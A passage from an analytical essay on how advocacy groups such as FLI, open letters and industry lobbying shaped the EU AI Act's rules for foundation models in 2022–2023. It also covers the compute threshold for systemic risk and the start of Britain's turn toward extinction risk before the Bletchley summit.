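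### Allies who did not fear extinction

FLI borrowed much of its case about small firms from ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that promotes responsible AI, and credited ALLAI in both of its 2022 papers. ALLAI had little interest in speculation about the far future. In its explainer on general-purpose AI, ALLAI (2023) warns readers not to confuse the technology with human-level AI, which it says does not exist. ALLAI also criticised the Council's definition as vague because it included pattern detection, which nearly every AI system does.

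Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, took a similar position in April 2022. It wanted the original developers to share the duties with firms that adapted their models. Kris Shrishak, of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, and Uuk argued in *The EU AI law will not be future-proof* (2022) that leaving general-purpose AI out of the Act endangered fundamental rights as well as safety.

The most striking agreement came in April 2023, after the Council had finished. Three weeks after FLI's open letter calling for a pause in AI development, the AI Now Institute and its allies published their brief on general-purpose AI. Its co-authors included Timnit Gebru, whom Google had dismissed after a dispute over a paper on the harms of large language models. Mark Surman, president of the Mozilla Foundation, cited her in the foundation's *AI experts say GPAI poses serious risk* in support of regulating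 AI "rather than being distracted by hype".

The brief nonetheless called for much the same coverage as FLI had. It argued that some harms come from a developer's choice of data and design, so a firm that builds an application cannot remove them. In the hiring example, the Lyon firm could test its tool for bias but could not retrain the American company's model. The brief also rejected letting developers escape responsibility with a standard legal disclaimer, which is roughly what the French exemption allowed.

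AI Now's brief differed from FLI's position on how to check the models. FLI relied on an assessment before sale, whereas the brief warned that narrow tests could become a box-ticking exercise. The brief came too late to affect the Council's position. But together with the earlier work by ALLAI and Mozilla, it suggests that others would have demanded rules for general-purpose AI even without FLI.

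### What can FLI take credit for?

There is good evidence that two or three people gained access to several governments and the office of a senior MEP. Zenner's praise is evidence of reputation, though, and he was not a neutral witness, because Voss had already proposed a version of FLI's idea in a draft committee opinion. Meeting records don't help much either. By January 2023, MEPs had declared 28 meetings on AI with Google and 11 with EDRi, while FLI was not in the top ten. But MEPs' assistants don't have to declare their meetings, and one told Corporate Europe Observatory that successful lobbyists prefer to see assistants, who do the drafting.

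FLI also deserves some credit for putting general models on the agenda. It raised the problem in August 2021, when the Commission saw no need to define them. It approached the French government before or early in its presidency and published its three articles in March 2022, and the French reversed the Slovenian exemption in May. This timing is consistent with FLI having influenced the French, but doesn't show that it was decisive. Voss, ALLAI and other governments were pressing the same point, and moving duties from European firms to American ones was likely to appeal to the French government whatever it thought of AI risk. FLI probably made the reversal more likely, but it may not be possible to say more without the French officials' account.

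Two similarities between FLI's definition of general-purpose AI and the Council's final one are weak evidence of FLI's influence, because FLI copied the wording from the Council. Both definitions refer to "generally applicable functions" and give the same examples in the same order, from image recognition to translation. Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021) shows that this wording was already in the Slovenian draft, four months before FLI's recommendations.

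FLI and the French also numbered their new articles 4a to 4c. FLI wrote in its May paper that the French were considering moving the Slovenian article to 4a, so FLI may have followed their plan. The French text does not include the demands that would have pointed more clearly to FLI, an outside assessor and coverage without an exemption.

FLI is more likely to have influenced the wording of the manipulation ban. It had objected in writing to a test based only on a system's objective, and the final law also covers effects. But Tudorache wanted a wider ban too, and no dated draft links the change to FLI.

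FLI had achieved no concrete results by February 2023. The Council had left it to the Commission to set the duties, the Parliament had yet to decide on any, and OpenAI could sell access to its models in Europe on the same terms as before.

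## What did the open letters of 2023 change in Brussels?

Two open letters in the spring of 2023 won the advocates far more attention than two years of quiet lobbying had. In March, FLI called for a pause in training the most powerful AI models. In May, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. MEPs answered the first letter within weeks, and the president of the European Commission read the second aloud in September. But the Parliament's negotiators had drafted many of their rules for general-purpose AI before either letter appeared.

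### A pause, then a single sentence

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 eight days earlier. The signatories wanted a pause that outsiders could verify, and wanted governments to impose one if the companies didn't agree quickly. Laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, which should make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

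The proposed pause was narrower than many headlines suggested. The Future of Life Institute explained in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause*, published on 31 March 2023, that the pause would not cover AI research in general or systems already on the market, so ChatGPT could have stayed online.

The letter also listed longer-term policies, including dedicated regulators, liability for harm, outside audits, watermarks for synthetic content, and tracking of "large pools of computational capability". This list mattered more in Brussels than the pause, because the EU could write such measures into law but had no practical way to make a laboratory in San Francisco stop training a model.

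FLI had also changed its argument. Its 2022 papers for legislators dealt with bias, privacy and the burden on small European firms. In 2023 it publicly asked whether anyone should build "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us".

Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories on 29 March, and by 5 May there were 27,565. They included Elon Musk, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. Nicolas Miailhe, founder of The Future Society, and FLI's own Mark Brakel also signed. A few DeepMind researchers signed, but the heads of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic did not, and none of those companies announced a pause.

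The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* of 30 May asked for much less. It reads, in part, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". It recommends no policy, so a company could endorse it without changing anything it did. According to its preamble, the aim was to open up discussion and make it widely known how many experts took the most severe risks seriously. The three chief executives who had not signed the pause letter all signed this statement, as did Microsoft's chief technology officer and chief scientific officer.

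### Twelve MEPs answer

The best direct evidence that the pause letter reached lawmakers is the reply that 12 MEPs published on 17 April, titled "a call to action on very powerful AI from the European Parliament". The title overstated the reply's standing, since the Parliament had not voted on it, but the signatories were the people writing the Parliament's version of the AI Act. They included both rapporteurs, Dragoş Tudorache and Brando Benifei, and eight shadow rapporteurs, who negotiate for their political groups. The signatories came from five groups, from the Greens to the right-wing European Conservatives and Reformists.

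The 12 wrote that they shared some of the pause letter's concerns but disagreed with "some of its more alarmist statements". They agreed with what they called its core message, that the rapid evolution of powerful AI needed "significant political attention". This was a generous reading of a letter whose main demand was to stop training. None of the 12 asked for a pause, and the closest they came was to invite other countries, "including non-democratic ones", to exercise restraint.

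The politicians working on the AI Act promised that it would include rules "specifically tailored to foundation models". They also called on Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, and Joe Biden, then the American president, to convene a world summit on AI, and urged companies to keep control over how their AI evolved. That last concern was close to the advocates' central fear, although the politicians had spent two years on a law about uses of AI such as hiring and policing.

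Tudorache said the call for a pause was "unnecessarily alarmist" but also "another signal we need to focus serious political attention on the issue", Fox News reported. The word "another" suggests that the letter reinforced a view he already held. In explaining what had changed their minds, the MEPs first cited public access to powerful AI and its rapid improvement over the previous year, which they wrote had "prompted us to pause and reflect on our work". They mentioned FLI's letter only in the next paragraph.

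Max Tegmark, FLI's president, said he was "delighted" with the reply. He told Reuters, in a story carried by The Jerusalem Post, that a key goal had been "to mainstream the conversation about policymaking and regulation". He said many people had wanted to discuss the subject but feared looking like "paranoid Luddites". The letter met that goal, but Tegmark named it after the reply had arrived, and it was much easier to meet than the one in the letter itself.

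Other organisations besides FLI were pressing European authorities that month. *OpenAI's ChatGPT faces U.S. FTC complaint* (Meyer, 2023) reported on 30 March that campaigners wanted European regulators to step in over ChatGPT. TNW reported that Italy temporarily banned the chatbot and that France and Spain opened investigations into it over data privacy. An MEP who felt under pressure to act in mid-April had several reasons to, most of them concerning ChatGPT.

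### Which came first?

If the letters shaped the Parliament's rules, the relevant clauses should appear in drafts written after the letters. The main dates are these.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| 14 March 2023 | The rapporteurs present their rules for general-purpose AI; OpenAI releases GPT-4 |
| 22 March | Date on FLI's pause letter, which the press covers from 29 March |
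| 14 April | A Parliament draft sets out duties for makers of foundation models |
| 17 April | Twelve MEPs answer the pause letter |
| 27 April | The Parliament's political groups agree on a common text |
| 30 May | The Center for AI Safety publishes its statement on extinction |
| 14 June | The Parliament adopts its position |

The strongest evidence against the letter having caused the rules is that the rapporteurs presented their proposals on 14 March, before the letter was published. The date comes from Meyer (2023), who summarised a report by the news site Euractiv in *Regulators are coming for OpenAI* on 15 March and wrote that the rapporteurs had presented the proposals the day before. The proposals would have made OpenAI submit GPT-4 to external audits of its performance, predictability, safety and interpretability. OpenAI would also have had to document any risks it could not mitigate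 and look for biases in its training data.

Later documents support this second-hand account. In March, the rapporteurs defined general-purpose AI as a system "trained on broad data at scale", designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A month later, a leaked draft, *Compromise proposal on General purpose AI systems/value chain* (2023), used almost the same definition for what it called "foundational models". Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models* (2023) quotes this definition from the text that went to the plenary vote. The wording closely follows the definition Stanford researchers gave when they introduced the term "foundation model" in 2021. So the Parliament had settled on what to regulate, and on several of the main duties, before FLI's letter came out.

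What the 12 MEPs promised on 17 April was already written into a draft of the law. Four days earlier, Table.Media's *Parliament to add general-purpose AI to AI Act* (2023) had reported that the law would clearly include models like ChatGPT, though it was not yet clear how. The leaked draft of 14 April had a full article of duties for the makers of such models.

The groups' agreement of 27 April changed little. According to EURACTIV's *MEPs seal the deal on Artificial Intelligence Act*, MEPs "confirmed previous proposals" on foundation models. The only significant late change was a requirement that developers design generative AI in line with EU law and fundamental rights, including freedom of expression. MEPs also kept the word "purposeful" in the ban on manipulative AI, despite knowing that intent might be hard to prove. FLI had campaigned against tests of intent since 2021, but it lost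 that point even at the height of its publicity.

The release of ChatGPT fits the timing better than the open letters do. The Council's text of late 2022 had put off deciding on duties for general-purpose AI, and in early 2023 MEPs had set the subject aside. By mid-March, three and a half months after ChatGPT's release, the rapporteurs had detailed proposals. Agence Europe's *AI Act, emergence of new artificial intelligence systems such as ChatGPT* reported that these systems had led MEPs to rethink their plans and postpone a committee vote due on 26 April. After the political groups reached an agreement, Agence Europe again gave new AI systems as the reason the rapporteurs had taken up general-purpose AI, and added that some MEPs had favoured a separate law.

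In July 2023, the Future of Life Institute recommended that the negotiators extend the Act beyond "today's focus on ChatGPT" to cover systems that could act, for example by creating dangerous chemicals, or plan over longer periods. If the institute's pause letter had shaped the text, one would expect it to cover such systems more fully.

These dates are evidence only about the letters' influence. FLI had been lobbying on general-purpose AI since 2021, and that work may have influenced the March proposals.

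### What the Parliament adopted

The Parliament approved its position on 14 June by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to GALA, a network of advertising lawyers. Under the text that the European Parliament (2023) adopted, the maker of a foundation model would have to meet a set of duties before putting it on the market, whether it sold the model or released it as open source. It would have to:

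- identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, and document those it could not remove;
- check its training data for suitability and bias;
- reach appropriate levels of performance, predictability, interpretability, "corrigibility", safety and cybersecurity throughout the model's life;
- measure and limit the use of energy;
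- write documentation and instructions for firms that build on the model, and keep the technical papers for ten years;
- register the model in an EU database.

Makers of generative AI would also have to tell users that content came from a machine, build in safeguards against illegal content and publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training.

For the firm in Lyon that builds a hiring tool on an American company's model, this was a big improvement on the Council's text. The American company would have had duties of its own from the day the law applied, and it could not have escaped them by forbidding high-risk uses in its instructions. The list is closer to FLI's 2022 recommendations than to the pause letter. Those recommendations also included foreseeable risks, information for customers and registration. Others had asked for similar rules, though, and the Commission had already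 proposed registration for high-risk systems.

The text doesn't impose a pause, require a licence to train a model or mention extinction among the risks. A few phrases might still come from the letters, most plausibly those on computing power. Under the draft of 14 April, a new European AI Office would set a threshold for "large training runs", then "record and monitor" the ones it knew about. The Parliament kept this task in June. Three weeks before the draft, the pause letter had called for tracking large pools of computing power, and Meyer's summary of the March proposals doesn't mention the idea.

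This is only suggestive. Meyer was writing a short newsletter and may have left the clause out. The letter was about tracking hardware, while the draft was about tracking training. The general idea was also already in circulation, since FLI's letter quoted an OpenAI statement that leading developers might one day agree to limit how fast they increased computing power. A version of the draft from before 22 March could settle the question. Even if the clause came from the letter, it would have given officials a list of large training runs but no power to stop one.

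The drafters' use of "corrigibility" is better evidence of expert advice behind the scenes than of public pressure. AI safety researchers use the word for how readily people can correct a system or shut it down. It was not a normal term in European product law, so somebody who knew the safety literature had probably influenced the drafters. The word does not appear in the pause letter, which asks for AI that is "aligned, trustworthy, and loyal", among other qualities.

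The demand for independent experts can't have come from the letter, because the rapporteurs had already proposed external audits in March. It also became weaker afterwards. The April text required makers to involve independent experts in identifying and reducing risks, but the June text mentioned experts only as an example of an "appropriate" method. The article on foundation models also lost a requirement for "know your business customer" checks, under which a model's maker would have collected identity documents from the firms that used it. So there is little sign that the letters made the MEPs more determined in the final weeks.

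The extinction statement came too late to affect this text. The political groups had reached their deal a month earlier, and nearly all of them had agreed not to table alternative amendments. Two committees had approved the draft on 11 May by 84 votes to 7, according to the Parliament's press release.

### Extinction in the chamber

Three weeks after the vote, Fortune asked Benifei whether he shared the fear of extinction expressed by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (Vanham and Gordon, 2023, *EU's new A.I. regulation looks past 'existential risks'*). He replied that existential risks "are there", but that people should neither underestimate them nor debate them too much. Pressed further, he said, "Reality is about what happens today, not apocalyptic scenarios." He described the law as a way to reduce risks in employment, critical infrastructure, the courts and the democratic process.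 He did not welcome a debate about extinction if it distracted from the problems consumers already had.

Benifei had signed the MEPs' letter in April and led the drafting with Tudorache, so his description of the law's purpose is strong evidence against the idea that fear of extinction drove it. He may have had reason to play down extinction, since dwelling on it would have invited questions about how little the text did to prevent it, but the list of duties supports his description.

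In *2023 State of the Union Address by President von der Leyen*, delivered to the Parliament on 13 September, the Commission's president, von der Leyen (2023), warned against underestimating "the very real threats" of AI. She read out the Center for AI Safety's sentence in full, attributing it to "hundreds of leading AI developers, academics and experts". According to FLI, many European policymakers had not taken such risks seriously in early 2022.

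Von der Leyen then called for a global panel on AI's risks and benefits, modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate science for governments. Neither letter had asked for one, and France and Canada had promoted a similar idea in 2018. She urged quick adoption of the AI Act but did not ask for changes to make it address the risk of extinction. In the same passage she announced that AI start-ups could use Europe's supercomputers to train their models. She did not take up the MEPs' request that she convene a summit, and the British government hosted one at Bletchley Park that November.

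### Mostly words

The letters most clearly affected what politicians said. The release of ChatGPT can explain why von der Leyen devoted part of her speech to AI, but her comparison of AI to nuclear war came from the Center for AI Safety's statement. The chief executives' signatures probably made the statement safer for her to repeat, and she named developers first when she cited it, so industry deserves some of the credit.

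The letters' effect on the agenda is harder to judge. General-purpose AI was already before the Parliament, and the rapporteurs would almost certainly have regulated it without either letter. The pause letter gave 12 MEPs an occasion to look beyond the AI Act and call for international rules on "very powerful" AI. They might have done so anyway after the release of GPT-4, but they framed their appeal as an answer to FLI, which is a clearer result than most open letters produce. I think the letters had almost no effect on the AI Act's text, except possibly on the monitoring of large training runs.

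## Who won the fight over foundation models in late 2023?

Nobody won outright. France, Germany and Italy failed to replace binding rules for foundation models with codes of conduct, and safety advocates failed to make an outside check compulsory before a model went on sale. The Parliament had entered the trilogue wanting the same basic duties for every foundation model. The AI Act instead puts light duties on most of them and heavier ones on the few that took the most computing power to train, which is close to what Microsoft had asked for in October.

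### The October plan

Negotiators began discussing tiers in the autumn. According to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023), they were considering a top category of "very capable foundation models", with abilities that went beyond the state of the art and "may not yet be fully understood". Independent auditors would vet these models regularly, and developers would need a strategy for reducing risks. The Future Society estimated that the category would cover about ten companies.

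The press reported the plan on 17 October, but Microsoft already knew about it and had sent governments a paper on 13 October arguing that the Act should cover only the most capable models. Google wanted the top tier dropped, and compared having one to regulating how a factory makes a car instead of crash-testing the car. As a fallback, Google (2023) asked negotiators to define the tier by what models could do, not by computing power, and to leave the details to voluntary codes. Meta sent governments a 134-page table that imitated the negotiators' working document, with "Meta's suggestion" in the column where the agreed text would go.

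### Two start-ups and their governments

The American companies had no vote in the Council. France and Germany did, and each had an AI start-up it wanted to protect.

Mistral, founded in Paris in spring 2023, had 22 employees. Just over two months after its founding, its representatives met Roberto Viola, the head of the Commission's digital department (Corporate Europe Observatory, 2024). President Macron also hosted representatives of Mistral and Dust, another French AI company, for dinner. Dust's founder, Stanislas Polu, wrote afterwards that the "highest instance of the state" had turned his advice into an announcement within a week.

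Mistral's main lobbyist was Cédric O, France's digital minister until 2022. As minister, O had said "we need more regulation", even if Europe and America ended up with different rules. As an adviser to Mistral and one of its shareholders, he wrote that the Parliament's rules would effectively ban European language models. France's transparency authority had barred him from lobbying his former government colleagues, according to Corporate Europe Observatory.

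O also worked with the chairman of Airbus and a German venture investor to start an open letter from some 150 European companies. The *Open Letter EU AI Act* warned that the Act would bring disproportionate costs and liability and endanger Europe's "technological sovereignty", and asked for "proportionate, forward looking legislation".

In Germany, Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with ministers and state secretaries between June and November 2023, and its founder, Jonas Andrulis, met the whole cabinet at a retreat in August. The company argued in its lobbying papers that the law should regulate the uses of AI rather than the models themselves.

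Polu's account is better evidence of influence than the advocates can offer for the same months, since it describes a government acting on a company's advice within a week. But both governments wanted a national AI industry anyway. In April 2023 an internal memo at the German economy ministry had recommended making the ministry "visible" in AI because the press was covering the subject so heavily. The Commission had also already built its 2021 proposal on Aleph Alpha's argument about uses and models, and OpenAI and Microsoft had both made the same argument to EU officials.

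In February 2024 Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which invested €15 million. The journalist Luca Bertuzzi asked whether the companies were already preparing the deal during the trilogue. People involved in the talks had noticed that the big American companies lobbied less towards the end, when Mistral was doing their "dirty work". Green MEPs asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had been a front for Microsoft. The timing is suspicious, but Mistral had enough reason of its own to oppose rules on its products.

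By July 2025 Aleph Alpha, which Germany had backed, had turned from frontier models to business software, as Bertuzzi reported in *Germany's Aleph Alpha to join EU code of practice for AI models* (2025).

### The walkout and the three-country paper

The talks broke down on Friday 10 November. France, with support from Germany and Italy, now opposed any binding rules for foundation models. That left Spain, which chaired the Council, without a clear mandate, and the Parliament's representatives left the room together, Table.Media reported. Kai Zenner, the adviser to Axel Voss who had praised FLI a year earlier, told IAPP that on that day he would have put the Act's chances at 10 per cent at most. By the following Wednesday his estimate was back to 50-50, and the rapporteur Dragoş Tudorache said the Parliament was working out scenarios for the last session on 6 December.

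Table.Media reported on 17 November that the German and French industry federations had written to the negotiators to oppose the two tiers. A day later, Italy, France and Germany circulated a paper that also rejected the tiers. *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023) instead proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Each developer would have to publish a model card, a short document describing the model's purpose, limits and results in tests for bias and security. An oversight body could check the cards. The EU would impose no penalties at first. It could add them later only if developers repeatedly broke the transparency rules, and only after an impact assessment.

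In Reuters' *Exclusive-Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on future AI regulation* (2023), Germany's digital minister, Volker Wissing, said Europe had to regulate applications and not technology "if we want to play in the top AI league worldwide". Bareis asked how a rule could be mandatory if nobody enforced it.

France, Germany and Italy have almost half of the EU's population. Under the Council's voting rules, they needed only one more government to block the law, and Table.Media expected no majority for statutory rules. But the Parliament could also block it, and its negotiators rejected the three countries' proposal for self-regulation. Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for 'mandatory self-regulation' for foundation models* (2023) quotes a Parliament official as saying, "This is a declaration of war." If neither side moved, the Act would probably have to wait until after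 the European elections of June 2024.

### A broad opposition

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) replied within days. Its *Protect the EU AI Act* argued that it made sense to regulate models as products because companies such as OpenAI already sold access to them. It said the Commission could not enforce codes of conduct, as it had found when X, formerly Twitter, left its code on disinformation. It also argued that model cards would change little, because Google researchers had introduced them in 2019 and many developers already used them. FLI's *Miles Apart* (2023) compared the three-country paper with four other texts and found that the paper had the fewest provisions, falling short even of President Biden's executive order of that October.

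FLI exaggerated when it wrote that the three governments wanted to exempt foundation models "from regulation entirely". The governments wanted weak rules with delayed penalties.

Scientists also wrote letters. The first, on 24 October, was a general warning about AI, not about the trilogue, though Stuart Russell used it to complain that there were "more regulations on sandwich shops than there are on AI companies", as BusinessLIVE's *Nobel laureate among group of top scientists to pen letter* (2023) reported. Two later letters were sent directly to the governments blocking the rules. In AI4People's *The AI Act and the defense of the public good* (2023), dated 26 November, a group of academics accused France, Germany and Italy of representing "non-European interests", and noted that the commissioner in charge, Thierry Breton, had also criticised them. On 28 November, AI experts warned the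 German government that a weakened or failed Act would be "a historic failure".

ControlAI ran its own campaign in November and December, centred on a YouGov poll. YouGov surveyed about 1,100 adults in each of France, Germany, Italy and Spain between 21 and 28 November. ControlAI's *Polling Shows Europeans Want Legal Requirements for AI Development* (2023) reports that in all four countries, more than 80 per cent held model makers wholly or partly responsible for harm, and more than two-thirds wanted foundation model makers to prove that their models were safe. Support for registering large training runs with governments ranged from 63 per cent in France to 68 per cent in Germany.

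The samples were respectable, but a campaign group had commissioned the questions, and few respondents could have had a settled view on foundation models. The poll shows that binding rules would not have been unpopular, but not that any voter would have punished Macron or Germany's chancellor, Olaf Scholz, for blocking them.

Many of the others who wanted binding rules had no particular interest in extinction. Stanford CRFM (2023), a university research centre on foundation models, listed the positions of the various parties on 1 December. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents 45,000 businesses, still wanted duties on the model makers. The Ada Lovelace Institute, the AI Now Institute, Open Future and Europe's creative industries agreed, as did Yoshua Bengio, who said an exemption "goes completely against the European values of protecting the public".

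Loss of control played a small part in the public argument. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, cited calls to prepare for the moment when AI systems "start to outsmart humans". FLI wrote about malware, weapons, pathogens and small firms.

### What the Act requires

IAPP reported that negotiators had provisional terms for general-purpose models by early Thursday 7 December, the morning after the final session opened, and that police use of AI then held up the talks. Breton (2023) announced the deal in *Statement by Commissioner Breton* late on 8 December, after 37 hours of talks. The quick agreement on models suggests that much of the bargaining had happened beforehand. The German AI Association (2023) was already discussing a Commission compromise proposal on 30 November.

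Under the final Act, the maker of any general-purpose model must:

- write technical documentation, including on energy use, for the authorities;
- give firms that build on the model the information they need;
- have a policy for complying with copyright law;
- publish a summary of its training data.

If the model poses systemic risk, the maker must also:

- evaluate the model;
- assess and reduce its systemic risks;
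- report serious incidents;
- protect the model against cyberattacks.

Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023) describes an exemption for free and open-source models. Their makers need only have a copyright policy and a training-data summary, unless the model poses systemic risk. The rules took effect in August 2025, with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater. The Parliament had proposed 2 per cent or €10 million.

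*Foundation Models under the EU AI Act* (Bommasani, Hau and colleagues, 2024) counted 25 requirements in all. Most require companies to disclose information to the authorities or to business customers, and only the training-data summary goes to the public. The Parliament had wanted every maker to reduce risks, but under the final Act only makers in the upper tier have to.

The firm in Lyon with its hiring tool now gets documentation from the American company whose model it uses. If that model is in the upper tier, the American company must also test it and reduce its risks, but it can do this without an outside assessor.

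### Where the line falls

The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single additions or multiplications. Engineers estimate the total with a simple approximation:

compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a piece of text, usually a word or part of one. For each token, training takes about six operations for every parameter. About two of these, a multiplication and an addition, are used to make a prediction, and about four are used to work out how to adjust the parameters.

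Take a model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24

This is 63 per cent of the threshold, so the model falls in the lower tier. A model with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens is well above the line:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) = 3.8 × 10^25

The second set of figures is for Meta's Llama 3.1-405B. The smaller model could also cross the threshold with no additional parameters if its developers trained it on about 24 trillion tokens.

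Regulators can estimate computing power before anyone has used a model, which is the measure's main attraction. But it is a rough guide to danger, because a small model can be very capable or have millions of users. The AI Office can therefore also designate a model on other grounds, such as its test results or the number of businesses using it. The Centre for Future Generations called the threshold the most ambitious so far, since Biden's executive order had set one ten times as high, at 10^26. The Centre also warned that the Act could become a "paper tiger" if it was poorly enforced.

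Corporate Europe Observatory wrote in March 2024 that GPT-4 was the only system above the threshold, which was probably wrong even then. By August, Bommasani and colleagues had listed eight models from seven developers, two of which Google and Inflection had announced before the end of 2023. The list also included Mistral Large, so Mistral, the company that had fought the rules hardest, had a model in the upper tier within three months of the deal.

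### FLI's demands and the final text

Brakel and Uuk (2023), in *FLI Position Paper*, had set out what FLI wanted from the trilogue in July.

| FLI's demand | The final Act | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One broad definition that includes foundation models and generative AI | One definition, with no separate category for foundation models | Win |
| Duties in the law itself, not in later Commission acts | Duties in the law, with details in a code of practice | Win |
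| No escape for makers who forbid high-risk uses | Duties apply whatever uses the maker forbids | Win |
| Open-source models covered like any others | Full duties only for models with systemic risk | Partial win |
| An independent EU body, and access to models for vetted researchers | An AI Office inside the Commission, and no access for outside researchers | Partial win |
| Third-party assessment before sale | Makers assess their own models | Loss |
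| "Know your customer" checks | None | Loss |
| A computing threshold | 10^25 operations | FLI had not asked for one |

The wins are weaker evidence of FLI's influence than they look, because FLI had put together its definition from the Council's and the Parliament's texts, and the Parliament's version already met the other two demands.

One detail in the definition may have come from FLI, which had objected to the Parliament's phrase "trained on broad data at scale" because developers might train future models in simulations with less data. The final definition covers a model "including when trained with a large amount of data", so a large amount of data is no longer required. In *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) suggest a more general reason for the loose wording, that legislators wanted flexibility.

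FLI lost on outside assessment and customer checks, which neither the Council nor the Parliament had put in its text. Open source was different, because the Parliament had covered open-source foundation models in June and the exemption appeared during the trilogue. The exemption suited Mistral, which had released its first model openly that September.

FLI can't take credit for the threshold. In July it had opposed separate classes of general-purpose AI, although it was thinking of a different division, between models that other firms build on and those that companies sell directly. Spain, the Commission and Stanford CRFM backed two tiers, which CRFM wanted to base on a model's impact on society. The Act resembles the Stanford proposal in several respects, but not in its use of computing power.

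Microsoft did better than FLI. Besides seeking a focus on the most capable models, it had asked governments in September to remove the references to independent experts and to exempt models that were not on the market. The final Act requires no independent experts, and its definition excludes models used only for research before release. But Microsoft, Google and Meta lost on copyright, where they had wanted no disclosure.

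Mistral and Aleph Alpha were content as well. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, called the Act "perfectly manageable", and Andrulis credited "significant improvements on the finish line".

### Did ControlAI defeat the exemption?

ControlAI's *Campaign against exemptions for Foundation Models in the EU AI Act* lists two achievements, the first being that the campaign drew media and public attention to the attempted exemption. This is true, at least on a modest scale, because Davies (2023) reported the poll for Euronews in *The new EU AI Act is under threat from lobbyists* a week before the final session.

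The second is that ControlAI "defeated" the exemption. The three governments' proposal did fail, even if the companies behind it could accept what replaced it. The governments had opposed binding duties, two tiers and immediate penalties, and the final Act has binding duties, two tiers and fines. The watchdogs who followed the negotiations would still dispute that anybody defeated the exemption. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) and its French and German partners concluded that the Act "largely exempted" general-purpose AI, which goes too far.

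The dates suggest that ControlAI was not the cause. The Parliament's team walked out 11 days before YouGov began its fieldwork, and its negotiators rejected the three-country paper before anyone had seen the results. Zenner's odds had recovered by mid-November. The poll came out while governments were still deciding what to accept, and they were due to discuss foundation models on 1 December, so it could have added some pressure, but so could the letters of 26 and 28 November, the small-business lobby and Breton.

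Other participants divided the credit differently. The Future of Life Institute's *Wrapping Up Our Biggest Year Yet* (2023) thanked "AI experts, academics, civil society organizations, and many others" for the pushback, and listed the institute's own articles without mentioning ControlAI's campaign. The legal scholar Philipp Hacker had long argued for rules on foundation models. His *Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results* (2023) congratulated the lawmakers who "stayed strong".

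Hacker's version fits the evidence best, because the Parliament could refuse to pass the Act and had shown on 10 November that it might. Tudorache also told IAPP that the disputes over foundation models, policing and enforcement were "interlinked" and that negotiators had to solve them together, so the three governments may have given way on models partly to get more of what they wanted on police surveillance. ControlAI joined a fight that MEPs had already taken up, and at most made it slightly easier for them to hold out.

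## Why did the British government take up extinction risk in 2023?

In March 2023 the British government was still telling regulators not to dwell on hypothetical risks from AI. In November the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, welcomed world leaders to Bletchley Park to discuss whether AI could cause a catastrophe. Journalists who looked into the change found many links between the government's new AI team and effective altruism, through both people and money. But most of the team joined after Sunak had announced the summit, so these links had more to do with how the government studied extinction risk than with why it took the subject up.

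### Eight weeks in spring

Britain's earlier policy was deliberately relaxed. The UK government's *Establishing a pro-innovation approach to regulating AI* (2022) proposed asking regulators to look at "high risk concerns rather than hypothetical or low risks". Each existing regulator would handle AI in its own field. The government's white paper of 29 March 2023, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, kept this plan. GRC World Forums, a compliance publisher, pointed out that the white paper gave regulators no new powers and created no new offences. An academic study, *Artificial intelligence regulation in the United Kingdom*, argued that relying on specialist regulators had merit, but warned that ministers' wish to weaken checks could undermine the approach, particularly for general-purpose systems.

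The press began covering FLI's pause letter on the day the white paper came out. Two weeks later Ian Hogarth, an investor in AI start-ups, published an essay in the Financial Times about "God-like AI". He wrote that it could bring about "the obsolescence or destruction of the human race", a passage quoted in Longreads' *We Must Slow Down the Race to God-Like AI* (2023). Hogarth wanted companies to collaborate instead of racing, to spend more on research into controlling AI, and to accept some government oversight. A post on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, shared the essay under the title *We must slow down the race to God-like AI* (2023) and reported that it was apparently the most-read story on the newspaper's site. The poster didn't mind the paywall, because it meant a smaller and more elite readership.

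On 24 May, only eight weeks after the white paper, Sunak met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. In a joint statement, which the government published as *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), the four said they had discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats" (quoted in The National, 2023). The Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction came out six days later, so its publication can't explain the wording, but all three executives signed it and may already have seen a draft.

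Sunak announced the summit on 7 June and put Hogarth in charge of a new AI taskforce on 18 June. The government had created the taskforce in April with £100 million, largely so that Britain could build and use its own foundation models. Under Hogarth it concentrated on risk, and by September it was called the Frontier AI Taskforce. A legal scholar wrote on Inforrm, a media law blog, that claims of an existential threat "seem to have jolted" Sunak into action.

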